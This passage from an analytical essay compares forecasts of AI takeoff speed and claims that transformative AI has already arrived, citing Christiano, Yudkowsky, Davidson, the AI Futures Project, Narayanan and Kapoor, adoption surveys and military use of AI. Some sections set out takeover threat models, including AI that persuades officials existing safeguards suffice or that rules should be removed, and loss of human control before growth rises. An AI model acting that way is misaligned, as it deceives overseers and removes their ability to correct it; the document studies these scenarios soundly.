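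Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Human brains are a lot like chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano considered this the best argument for fast takeoff, though still a weak one, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI developers will try to make every version of their systems useful. Yudkowsky replied that a small set of genetic changes nonetheless made a huge range of abilities possible at once, so such designs exist and AI researchers could come across one.

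Writers since I. J. Good have not settled by argument whether takeoff will be fast or slow. The evolution of human intelligence can't settle it either, since it is one example of a jump and gives little idea of how often jumps happen. Events since 2021 favour Christiano a little, because companies now sell AI well short of superintelligence to very large numbers of people, which shows that the precursors are useful. But Yudkowsky had claimed only that the precursors would not transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, which is compatible with their being useful.

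His own forecast was that world output would grow by about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with growth never passing through 30 percent on the way to 3,000 percent. Ordinary growth figures are consistent with this forecast but do little to support it, because they would also be expected if no takeoff were coming. A four-year doubling of world output before superintelligence would show he was wrong.

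### How fast could a superintelligence learn?

Yudkowsky's scenario includes an AI that builds nanotechnology, and Bostrom also thought a superintelligence would have reasons to want it. Nobody has built nanotechnology of this kind, so the AI would have to find out how. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that a takeoff of days or weeks would probably fail at this step.

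According to Luuk, a fast catastrophe requires four conditions. A superintelligent AI must exist, it must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, it must quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world, and it must misuse that control. Luuk mainly disputes the quick acquisition of knowledge, because experiments take time and intelligence alone cannot speed up a chemical reaction.

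To put numbers on this, Luuk simulates agents that choose which hypothesis to test next. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random, and a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive. Its chance of picking a productive one is therefore:

β + (1 − β)r

If half of the hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent agent with a β of 0.9 has a 0.95 chance of choosing a productive one, and a regular agent with a β of 0.1 has a 0.55 chance. The superintelligent agent therefore finds productive hypotheses only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is productive, it finds them about 8 times as fast. The ratio can't go above 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1, however rare productive hypotheses become. In the simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. The length of each test mattered far more. Even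 an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical field, where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in a digital one, where each test took one.

The ceiling follows from the model's assumptions, which makes it less impressive. Luuk's agents use their intelligence only to choose the next test. A real scientist might also invent a quicker test, run many tests at once, or find something in existing data that makes a test unnecessary. The ratio of 9 is also an assumption, and another of Luuk's comparisons starts with an intelligence gap that allows a ratio of 1,000.

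The plain version of the objection is more convincing. Cells take time to grow and factories take time to build, so a superintelligence that needed new physical technology would probably need more than a few days. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is different, since software can run its own tests quickly, and most AI research is digital. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeoff could go from laboratory to nanotechnology in a week, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could improve its own software within months.

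### Davidson's model of compute and automation

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that replaced most of these analogies with a simulation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes profitably and within a year.

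Even the starting point would have great economic value. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for human labour. AI that did a fifth of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. When Davidson was writing, he estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of the work.

He then describes takeoff in terms of distance and speed. The distance is measured in *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the calculation, effective compute increases tenfold with no additional chips.

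Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 had taken about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he thought two more improvements of that size, or 90,000 times the compute, might be enough. Comparing brain sizes gave a much lower estimate. A brain 10 percent bigger seems to go with about five extra IQ points, and he concluded, by what he called heroic extrapolation, that 10 to 100 times the compute might be enough. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

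The speed depends on how quickly algorithms improve, chips deliver more computing per dollar, and budgets grow. With human effort alone, Davidson expected effective compute to roughly triple each year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

Once AI does half of the tasks in a research project, people can put all their time into the other half, so the project gets twice as much done. It may get even more done, because the developer can run many copies of the AI, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times what it was. With Davidson's guess about the strength of the bottlenecks, it can rise to at most 1/(1 − x)³ times what it was.

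| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same formula applies to research and to the whole economy. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more research. Davidson limited this feedback by assuming that ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad would argue, and that some work needs machines, or computing power for experiments, that extra thinking can't replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold.

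The estimate changed a good deal as he added these effects:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple version, human effort only | 8 |
| More realistic bottlenecks, human effort only | 12 |
| AI helps with research and raises output | 5 |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary at random | 3 |

The last version allows that AI research may be easier to automate than most other work, in which case AI would already be doing much of it by the time it could do 20 percent of tasks elsewhere. In a tenth of the simulations takeoff took less than ten months, and in another tenth more than twelve years. Davidson's own range was wider, from under four months to over twenty years. He also expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten.

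Davidson's takeoff might well be fast by Christiano's test, although Davidson was developing the gradualist side of the argument and his model has no sudden jumps. In the model, AI goes from being very useful to being able to do everything in three years, which leaves little time for a four-year doubling of output.

Davidson's predicted timing has held up much worse than the mechanism in his model. His median for AGI was 2043, and he expected investors to "wake up" to AI when it could do about 6 percent of tasks. Astral Codex Ten put that point at around 2034 and already thought it "way too conservative" in 2023. It also found that most changes to the model's inputs only moved the explosion earlier or later, although a preset of conservative values removed it.

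More importantly, Davidson's model ignores the time between building an AI and putting it to use. This could be a large omission, since electric motors took decades to spread through American factories. His three-year forecast is about what AI will be able to do. Effects on output could take much longer, so the whole takeoff in ability might happen with little change in the growth figures.

### Could people lose control before output rises?

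Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that growth figures could be even more misleading than this. He cares most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argues that it could easily come before world output accelerates at all.

Faster growth and the loss of control would both result from more capable AI, each after some delay. But they may require different AI abilities, and the delays may differ. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them to happen together.

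An AI that speeds up the whole economy probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to build factories and robots before its designs are worth anything. But an AI that advises a political faction could be worth the price even at a million dollars a day. It could gain time to become stronger without conquering anyone, just by persuading officials that existing safeguards were good enough. Economic output could also stay flat because rival governments kept their best systems secret.

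Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and anyone else would have found this very hard to reverse. Yet world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850, so a person who waited for the growth figures would have noticed European dominance about 150 years late.

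It's a good example of power shifting without growth, but it doesn't show how likely this is with AI. Kokotajlo says that the comparison is far from perfect and that the point of no return could just as well come after growth takes off. He also mentions that someone might apply the comparison to the present, with the internet as the sailing ships and AI as the steam engine. The decisive shift in power would then come before AI, so this gives little support to the view that AI itself has already transformed the world.

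Instead of output, he would judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give people a warning
- whether the important AI systems differ from one another
- whether many people are worried
- whether several projects are at the front
- whether the world has already become strange

The more of these that hold, the slower the takeoff. They are closer than GDP to what people want to know, but they are much vaguer, and two observers could easily disagree about whether the world has become strange.

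### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months in 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model*, published that December, is an attempt to calculate such a takeoff properly, and it has three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over programming. It ends with the *Automated Coder*, which can replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research and people are no longer needed for it.

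Programming matters less over time because the company runs short of computing power for its experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so the speed of takeoff depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

The group measures this by how long AI takes to double the speed of research, and then to double it again, if only taste improves. If each doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before, all the doublings up to some physical limit together take only about 3.3 times as long as the first. In the model's median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, so the tenth takes about five times as long as the first and research speed doesn't explode. The doublings do get faster in 38 percent of the simulations. In practice, more computing power would also speed up research, so the median case is still a takeoff,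 but a less dramatic one.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, used the model to estimate a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and the economy in general.

With Lifland's inputs, the model also predicted a later date for a superhuman programmer, December 2031, than the January 2027 predicted by the comparable version of the group's earlier model. About two years of the five-year difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can program without help. The estimate fell partly because the earlier model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad's objection, or one very like it, therefore affected the best-known forecast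 of a fast takeoff.

Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's second-quarter update added two ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers.

The programming estimate starts from Kokotajlo's view that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expects that gain to double every five months, and he associates the Automated Coder with a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

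The answer depends heavily on the starting point, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current speed-up is 1.04 times. From there, the same calculation takes almost nine doublings and about 44 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2030. The delay is fairly small for such a large change in the evidence, because steady doubling soon makes up for a low start. A slowdown in the doubling itself would undermine the forecast much more.

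The group was encouraged that all its methods gave similar dates. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

The second-quarter update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. Earlier versions assumed that a better algorithm improved AI immediately, but the revised simulation includes the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits. The group estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. Its forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as the technology allows, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

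By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. He also said that if AI stopped improving altogether, he would expect a transformation on the scale of the internet over twenty years. Although he is one of the best-known believers in a near takeoff, this estimate places the impact of today's AI below that of the industrial revolution.

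### Other forecasts, and how far to trust them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built a model called GATE. According to the AI Futures Project, it works much like Davidson's model, in which AI gradually automates tasks and this speeds up research. With its median inputs, GATE reaches AGI in 2034. When the AI Futures Project put recent data into Davidson's model, the date moved from the early 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because both computing power and algorithms had improved faster than he expected. Neither Epoch AI nor Davidson claims that their model gives a good account of what happens after AI has taken over AI research, so both models are more useful for studying the period before then.

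METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a much simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with eight adjustable inputs instead of 33. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research. In most simulations, research output is between 300 and 3,000 times higher by 2035. Both happen without complete automation of programming or superhuman research taste. A takeoff could therefore be enormous even if it came several years later than Kokotajlo expects and by a less dramatic route.

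The models share most of their assumptions, including that more effective compute brings more ability and that existing methods can reach transformative AI, so the closeness of their dates does not confirm them. If progress needs a new kind of AI, all of the models could be wrong, and takeoff might stall for decades or come as the sudden jump that Yudkowsky expects. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody has independently validated the influential models, and they recommend the kind of adversarial checking that climate models go through.

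Predictions about the speed of takeoff are also hard to check before a takeoff has happened. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability can turn out wrong within months, and several already have. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said that he trusted his group's model less on takeoff speeds than on dates, and that he didn't expect much evidence about those speeds in the next year.

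## How does the claim of arrival differ from takeoff models, and can both be true?

The claim that transformative AI has already arrived and the takeoff models are mostly about different things, so some versions of them can both be true. Takeoff models track how capable the best AI is or how fast the economy grows, while Shehu looks at who makes decisions and whether anyone can check them. A country could hand many of its decisions to AI that nobody can check while its economy kept growing at 3 percent a year. A fast or slow takeoff could still follow, or none at all.

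Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor expect no takeoff at all. They expect AI to change the economy and society profoundly, but over decades, as electricity did. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

| Position | Quantity tracked | Threshold | Event or process | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
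| Already arrived | Decisions that AI makes or shapes, and people's ability to check them | No agreed line; people see in hindsight that they crossed it | Process | Oversight weakens further unless institutions catch up |
| Slow takeoff | World output | A complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Process lasting years | Extremely powerful AI appears in a world that weaker AI has transformed |
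| Fast takeoff | Ability of the best AI, above all at AI research | AI that can improve AI without people | Close to an event | Superintelligence soon afterwards, in a world that had changed little |
| AI as normal technology | How far organisations have reorganised around AI | None; no laboratory milestone is decisive | Process lasting decades | People spend less time on cognitive work and more on directing and checking AI |

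Another year of 3 percent growth would be compatible with every row except a slow takeoff that was already well advanced. This is one reason the argument can go on for so long without anyone having to change their position.

### Which positions conflict?

Someone can believe that AI already runs much of society and also expect a fast takeoff, because widespread reliance on AI doesn't prevent a later jump in its capabilities. For example, hospitals, banks and ministries could come to rely on something like today's AI, and a few years later one company could automate its research and reach superintelligence within months.

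The conflict is with the other half of the fast-takeoff view, that AI changes the world little before the jump. If hospitals and ministries had already been through a change as large as industrialisation, that half would be false however sudden the jump was. A later fast takeoff is therefore compatible with the modest claim that AI has become infrastructure, but not with the claim that AI has already caused a second industrial revolution. Yudkowsky's forecast allows for slightly more change beforehand, because he stated it in terms of economic growth, and a society could lose track of how it makes decisions without any effect on its growth figures.

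The slow takeoff model and the claim of arrival agree that weaker AI can transform the world before anyone builds powerful AGI, but they disagree about whether it has done so. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement over takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI, and he expected weaker AI to have "radically transformed the world" by then. People who believe transformative AI has arrived can say that they are describing this transformation. But his version involves economic growth of about 19 percent a year, which people would notice as it happened.

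Slow and fast takeoff exclude each other by definition. In both, world output eventually doubles in a single year, but a four-year doubling comes first only in a slow takeoff. If output never doubles in a year, the world may look much more like the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect in "AI as Normal Technology". Despite its name, slow takeoff is therefore much closer to fast takeoff than to their view.

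The sharpest long-run conflict is between fast takeoff and normal technology, but the two views hardly conflict over the next few years. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, after some of their members had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as the best humans, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if people built and deployed it within a decade.

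The believers in a fast takeoff gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and both camps thought the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence for either camp. The joint essay is also some evidence against the already-arrived view, since two groups who disagree about almost everything in the long run both placed the big change in the future. They may both be wrong, and neither was measuring what Shehu cares about.

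### Has takeoff already begun?

In 2025, close followers of the takeoff debate disagreed about whether a takeoff was under way. Those who thought so pointed out that older models treated takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, as if AI would reach human level at everything at once. AI's abilities turned out to be much more uneven. Some programs are not AGI but can do things that most people once assumed only AGI could do. They are better than most humans in some areas and already make programmers and mathematicians more productive. On this view, takeoff has begun under conditions that the models didn't foresee.

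Sceptics replied that Christiano's argument was largely about effects on society. He expected incredibly powerful AI to emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", and 2025 was clearly not like that. World output hadn't doubled over any four-year period, and AI had no obvious effect on its growth. Perhaps takeoff hadn't started and there was little evidence yet about its speed, or perhaps it had started and was the kind Christiano would call fast.

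The reply is right about Christiano, but it doesn't refute the claim that takeoff has begun, because the claim uses "takeoff" to describe AI's abilities and the reply uses it to describe the economy. Both could be right, in which case takeoff would have begun gradually in the laboratory and still count as fast by the doubling test.

Short forecasts for superintelligence also make a fast takeoff seem more likely, because they leave too little time for a complete four-year doubling. Some people who expected superintelligence soon therefore became more confident in a fast takeoff as AI improved, even though the improvement was fairly smooth.

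One commenter in these debates said that AI may become extremely powerful before it becomes very transformative. The commenter argued that companies were scaling up their models much faster than the models were producing economic value, and that automated AI research would widen the gap. The commenter offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central prediction would fail, and would have been surprised if the world economy doubled even once before growth became far faster.

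A fast takeoff doesn't need a sudden jump when AI goes from doing 99.99 percent of a person's work to doing all of it. By the formula in Davidson's model, a project in which AI does 99.99 percent of the tasks already gets at least 10,000 times as much done as it would without AI. An opponent couldn't imagine a magical threshold between 99.99 percent and all of the work, which is a fair objection to a jump at the very end but not to a fast takeoff.

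The best evidence for gradual progress is investment. People who expected gradual progress correctly predicted that investors would put enormous sums into AI well before it was superintelligent. People who expected a fast takeoff did not predict this. But investment reflects what investors expect AI to do, so it is better evidence for gradual progress than for a transformation that has already happened.

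### The world that later AI enters

Most arguments about takeoff focus on the most dramatic change and pay less attention to what comes before it. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the order of events as a separate question. Early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, and so affect how later changes turn out. The paper illustrates this with three paths.

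In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, so institutions much like today's have to deal with it. This is a fast takeoff in the full sense, because the jump is sudden and the world has changed little before it.

In a *turbocharged economy*, AI carries out larger and larger tasks and speeds up growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents. Many lose their jobs, and a few become enormously rich. Research accelerates but still needs humans. An intelligence explosion begins only later, when quite different groups may be in power.

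In *epistemics first*, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought compares it to infrastructure that works in the background, rather than a tool used for a particular job or an agent that pursues a goal by itself. AI increasingly determines what people see and trust. When systems that act more independently arrive, people connect them to this existing infrastructure.

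Epistemics first comes closest in the takeoff literature to what Shehu describes, and it shows how transformative AI could arrive without spectacle before a takeoff. They differ on how the infrastructure will affect people's understanding. Forethought thinks that people who use the right systems could understand their strategic situation far better than anyone can today, and that large-scale deliberation may become feasible. It also warns that AI assistants could mislead many people. Shehu fears that society will become unintelligible to the people living in it. Both outcomes seem possible, and which one the same technology produces might depend on how well the ministry using it is run.

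Forethought expects this change to start with buggy, exploratory software, followed by applications that, like social media, alter how people interact on a broad scale without much effect on the global balance of power. It expects something comparable to literacy, computers or liberal democracy only after that. These stages are useful for judging claims of arrival. Literacy may well be comparable to the industrial revolution, but social media isn't, and AI that people merely use everywhere could still be at the social-media stage.

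A sceptic could object that AGI will come too quickly for any of this to matter. Forethought disagrees for three reasons: today's systems seem close to being able to power important changes, technologies rarely improve in large jumps, and adoption can be sudden once a product is good enough. The second is much the same as Christiano's argument, so it is open to Yudkowsky's objection that usefulness can jump even when the technology improves smoothly. The first is stronger, but it depends on having enough time before AGI arrives. Two years would be enough for a new kind of search engine to spread, but probably not for a government to rebuild how it makes decisions.

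Whether epistemics comes first may also depend partly on people's choices. Forethought suggests that funders and developers could speed up work on tools for coordination and shared understanding, so that people have them before superintelligence arrives.

### Why electricity counts as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor's use of "normal" misleads a lot of readers. They apply it even to electricity and the internet, which they call transformative. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and beyond human control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan said that "normal" doesn't mean mundane, like a hammer or a toothbrush, and put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. A change that large would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but one on the scale of electricity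 would not. It is therefore a little unclear how large a change Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though they are much clearer that it will be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. In *diffusion*, the products gradually come into use, first through early adoption, when users learn what they are good for, and then through adaptation, when organisations, laws and jobs change to suit the products. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference pair each stage with a way to measure it, and his keynote uses software engineering as the example.

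| Stage | Example from software engineering | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Better language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | Coding agents | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Programmers work out which ways of using the agents are reliable | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Perhaps each team has its own tailored software, and software companies lose their purpose | Economic indicators |

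Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades. In July 2026 he said it had not really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI unusually early. Better models don't speed it up much, because most of the obstacles aren't limits of the models. A new medical treatment may need clinical trials with thousands of people over ten to fifteen years. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious to everyone.

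Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, argues that "deployment is not diffusion", which complicates quick claims that transformative AI has arrived. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. The guide dismisses the speed at which ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users on similar grounds.

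Yet Narayanan also agrees, in one sense, with people who say that AGI is already here. He thinks existing AI has the economic potential to be transformative, and that people would overcome the obstacles over a couple of decades even if the models never improved again. This is the sufficiency argument of 2021 on a longer timetable. Although Narayanan views AI as a normal technology, he seems to rate existing AI more highly than Kokotajlo, who expects a takeoff soon but thinks that today's AI without further progress would matter about as much as the internet.

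Some of the obstacles to adoption are technical, though. Narayanan reports that people trying to deploy AI mention reliability more than any other concern. An agent that succeeds at 70 percent of tasks might get the same 70 percent right every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, which would make it close to useless for automation. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, which helps to explain slow adoption. But developers can work on reliability, so a burst of progress in AI research could remove one of the main barriers much sooner than he expects.

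### Could AI remove the barriers itself?

Critics object that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. The pair's original essay drew on about fifty uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as criminal sentencing and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

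The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures are too far apart to be measuring the same habit, and neither is a safe basis for a theory of diffusion.

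The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument when it says that a takeoff doesn't require everyone to adopt AI quickly. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can immediately use a new model in their own research. Hospitals that are slow to adopt AI wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion inside such a company. Once the company had superintelligence, it could use it to persuade officials to remove the bureaucratic rules that slow adoption elsewhere.

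Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn from the real world at the real world's speed, as self-driving cars did over two decades. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took so long to develop because they needed far more data than a person does, and that might change.

*The real AI deploys itself* extends this reply to the whole economy. Skilled people can already overcome most of the obstacles that slow AI down, but there aren't many of them. AI that matched the best humans could supply as many scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists as its owners wanted. A company could offer free consultants to plan the changeover and a free one-month trial of an AI workforce. If regulators objected, it could, like Uber, break the rules and expand until customers would be angry to lose the service.

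Much of this seems right for AI that good, but Luuk's point about slow experiments still applies. A brilliant lobbyist might persuade a regulator to accept a shorter drug trial, but couldn't find out in a month whether patients survive for five years. The argument also depends partly on defining "real AI" as AI at least as good as the top human experts. *The real AI deploys itself* accepts that friction will still matter for other AI for the foreseeable future, so the two sides agree that people and organisations largely determine how fast today's AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

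If AI did start to improve itself, organisations that had already built AI into their work could swap in the better models. The effects of a fast takeoff would then arrive sooner, because the change Shehu describes would already have removed some of the barriers.

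## How deeply is AI built into working systems, and what happens when it is removed?

Many organisations that have AI haven't built it into their work. A bank might let its loan officers use a chatbot to summarise applications. The officers might later be unable to get through the applications without it. Or the bank might let the software approve and refuse loans with no officer looking at them. Use, reliance and decision are three degrees of dependence. Each needs its own evidence, and they don't have to come in that order. Most offices could manage for a week without a spam filter, even though it acts alone, while an intelligence analyst may rely heavily on software that has no power to act.

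### How many people use it

In May 2026, 19.5 percent of American firms were using AI, slightly down from the previous figure, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune (2026) reported in June. The share was highest among establishments with more than 250 employees, at 36.1 percent. The forecast for the following six months was 22.7 percent, but by December Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at a quarter of all firms and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms.

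Surveys of workers show higher rates of AI use than surveys of firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and that 16 percent used it daily. The two surveys are probably consistent, because large firms use AI more and employ a lot of people, and because someone can use a chatbot at a company that would report not using AI.

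The 16 percent figure is the better measure of reliance, since hardly anybody relies on a tool they open a few times a year. Even daily use is weak evidence of reliance. Fortune also cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of workers had bypassed their AI tools and done the work by hand. Workers who can do that don't yet depend on AI.

### Two days without AI

The journalist A. J. Jacobs thinks that even turning on a light is using AI, though none of these surveys would count it. In October 2025 he tried to spend 48 hours without AI and described the attempt in the New York Times. According to *Life without AI is not so easy*, he decided to avoid machine learning as well as generative AI. Machine learning covers any program that improves its predictions from data and has been widespread since the 2000s. Generative AI, which produces text and images, reached the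 public in 2022.

Under the wider definition of AI, Jacobs could do almost nothing without using it. His phone used AI to recognise his face, and Gmail used it to catch spam. New York's electricity company feeds data from more than four million meters into an AI program that assesses voltage and helps to prevent equipment failures. The city's reservoir system has a machine-learning tool that draws on more than 1,600 sensors. Credit card companies use AI to look for fraud, so Jacobs offered to pay for lunch with tiny gold horses, but the manager declined and he paid in cash. He collected rainwater, foraged for weeds in Central Park and finished his article by candlelight.

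David Karpf, a professor who writes about technology and politics, objects that the result depends entirely on how AI is defined. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) says people used to call whatever computers could already do "machine learning" and keep "artificial intelligence" for what they couldn't do yet. Since about 2022, he says, "AI" has covered the old statistical tools, the most advanced models and systems that don't exist. Karpf thinks the experiment would have been trivially easy if Jacobs had given up only generative AI. He asks readers whether they would notice if Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all went down for two days.

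Karpf seems right about the definition, and his point matters for claims that transformative AI has arrived. An argument that cites the power grid to show that AI is everywhere, and the latest model to show that it is astonishing, describes a technology that nobody has, because the grid doesn't run on the latest model. If old machine learning is enough to count as transformative AI, then transformative AI arrived well before ChatGPT, and the recent excitement has little to do with it.

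His answer to his own question is weaker. He says he doesn't write code, and he accepts that the new tools are a pretty big deal for people who do. A programmer would notice within minutes if they were removed.

Even if everyone agreed on the definition, Jacobs's experiment would have another weakness, because he counted contact with AI, which is weaker than use. He tried to allow for degrees by scoring things from 1 to 10. The maple outside his window got a 1, because the parks department surveys its trees with AI, and the subway got a 2. But the maple would be there without the survey, and the water would still run without the sensors, at least for a while. Jacobs avoided services that AI touches, but he didn't test whether they would still work with the AI removed.

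### A formula for how deeply AI is embedded

In *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, Nogay (2026) argues that AI becomes the next general-purpose technology when it takes over decisions inside critical infrastructure, regardless of how it scores on ability tests. The April 2026 paper proposes two quantities, each between 0 and 1, meant to measure how close AI is to that point.

The first is an autonomy index, the average of four scores: how many operational decisions the system makes without a person overriding it, how far it carries them out itself, how well it adapts in real time, and how far it can modify itself.

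The second is the *infrastructure coupling coefficient*, which multiplies three scores together:

coupling = energy penetration × data dependence × physical embedding

Nogay multiplies the scores, so a system that scores near zero on any of them has almost no coupling. Multiplying autonomy by coupling then gives a "transition potential", and AI qualifies once this passes some threshold.

| Domain | Autonomy | Coupling | Transition potential |
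|---|---|---|---|
| Smart electricity grids | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Finance | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Research laboratories | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Manufacturing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Power grids are rated as highly coupled because their software affects physical flows of power. It forecasts demand, adjusts generation to match, and charges and discharges storage automatically. Its autonomy score is lower because safety rules limit how far it may change itself. Finance is rated higher on autonomy and lower on coupling. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell faster than any person could intervene, though mostly within strategies that people set in advance, and their link to the physical world is indirect.

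These numbers can't support a claim about how embedded AI is, because nobody measured them. Nogay calls them illustrative and says they show only relative positions. The threshold has no stated value, but the table labels manufacturing as having made the transition and grids as near it, which would put the threshold somewhere between 0.49 and 0.64.

The formula would have problems even with real data. Finance gets a middling score partly because money isn't physical, so a country could let AI decide every loan application and still have only moderate coupling in its banks. Nogay gives electricity an autonomy of about zero because it makes no decisions, and since the formula multiplies its terms, electricity's transition potential is also about zero. The formula may fairly describe how decisions move from people to machines, which is what Shehu worries about, but it can't show whether the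 result is as large as earlier transformations.

How closely a system is coupled to AI doesn't show what would happen if the software stopped. A grid operator that uses a very good forecasting model but keeps an adequate older one in reserve is highly coupled to the new model without being very dependent on it.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The most serious case of reliance on AI in 2026 was military. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines large amounts of classified information for American commanders. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system included Anthropic's model Claude, and that it provided real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority during the war with Iran that began in February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in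 24 hours.

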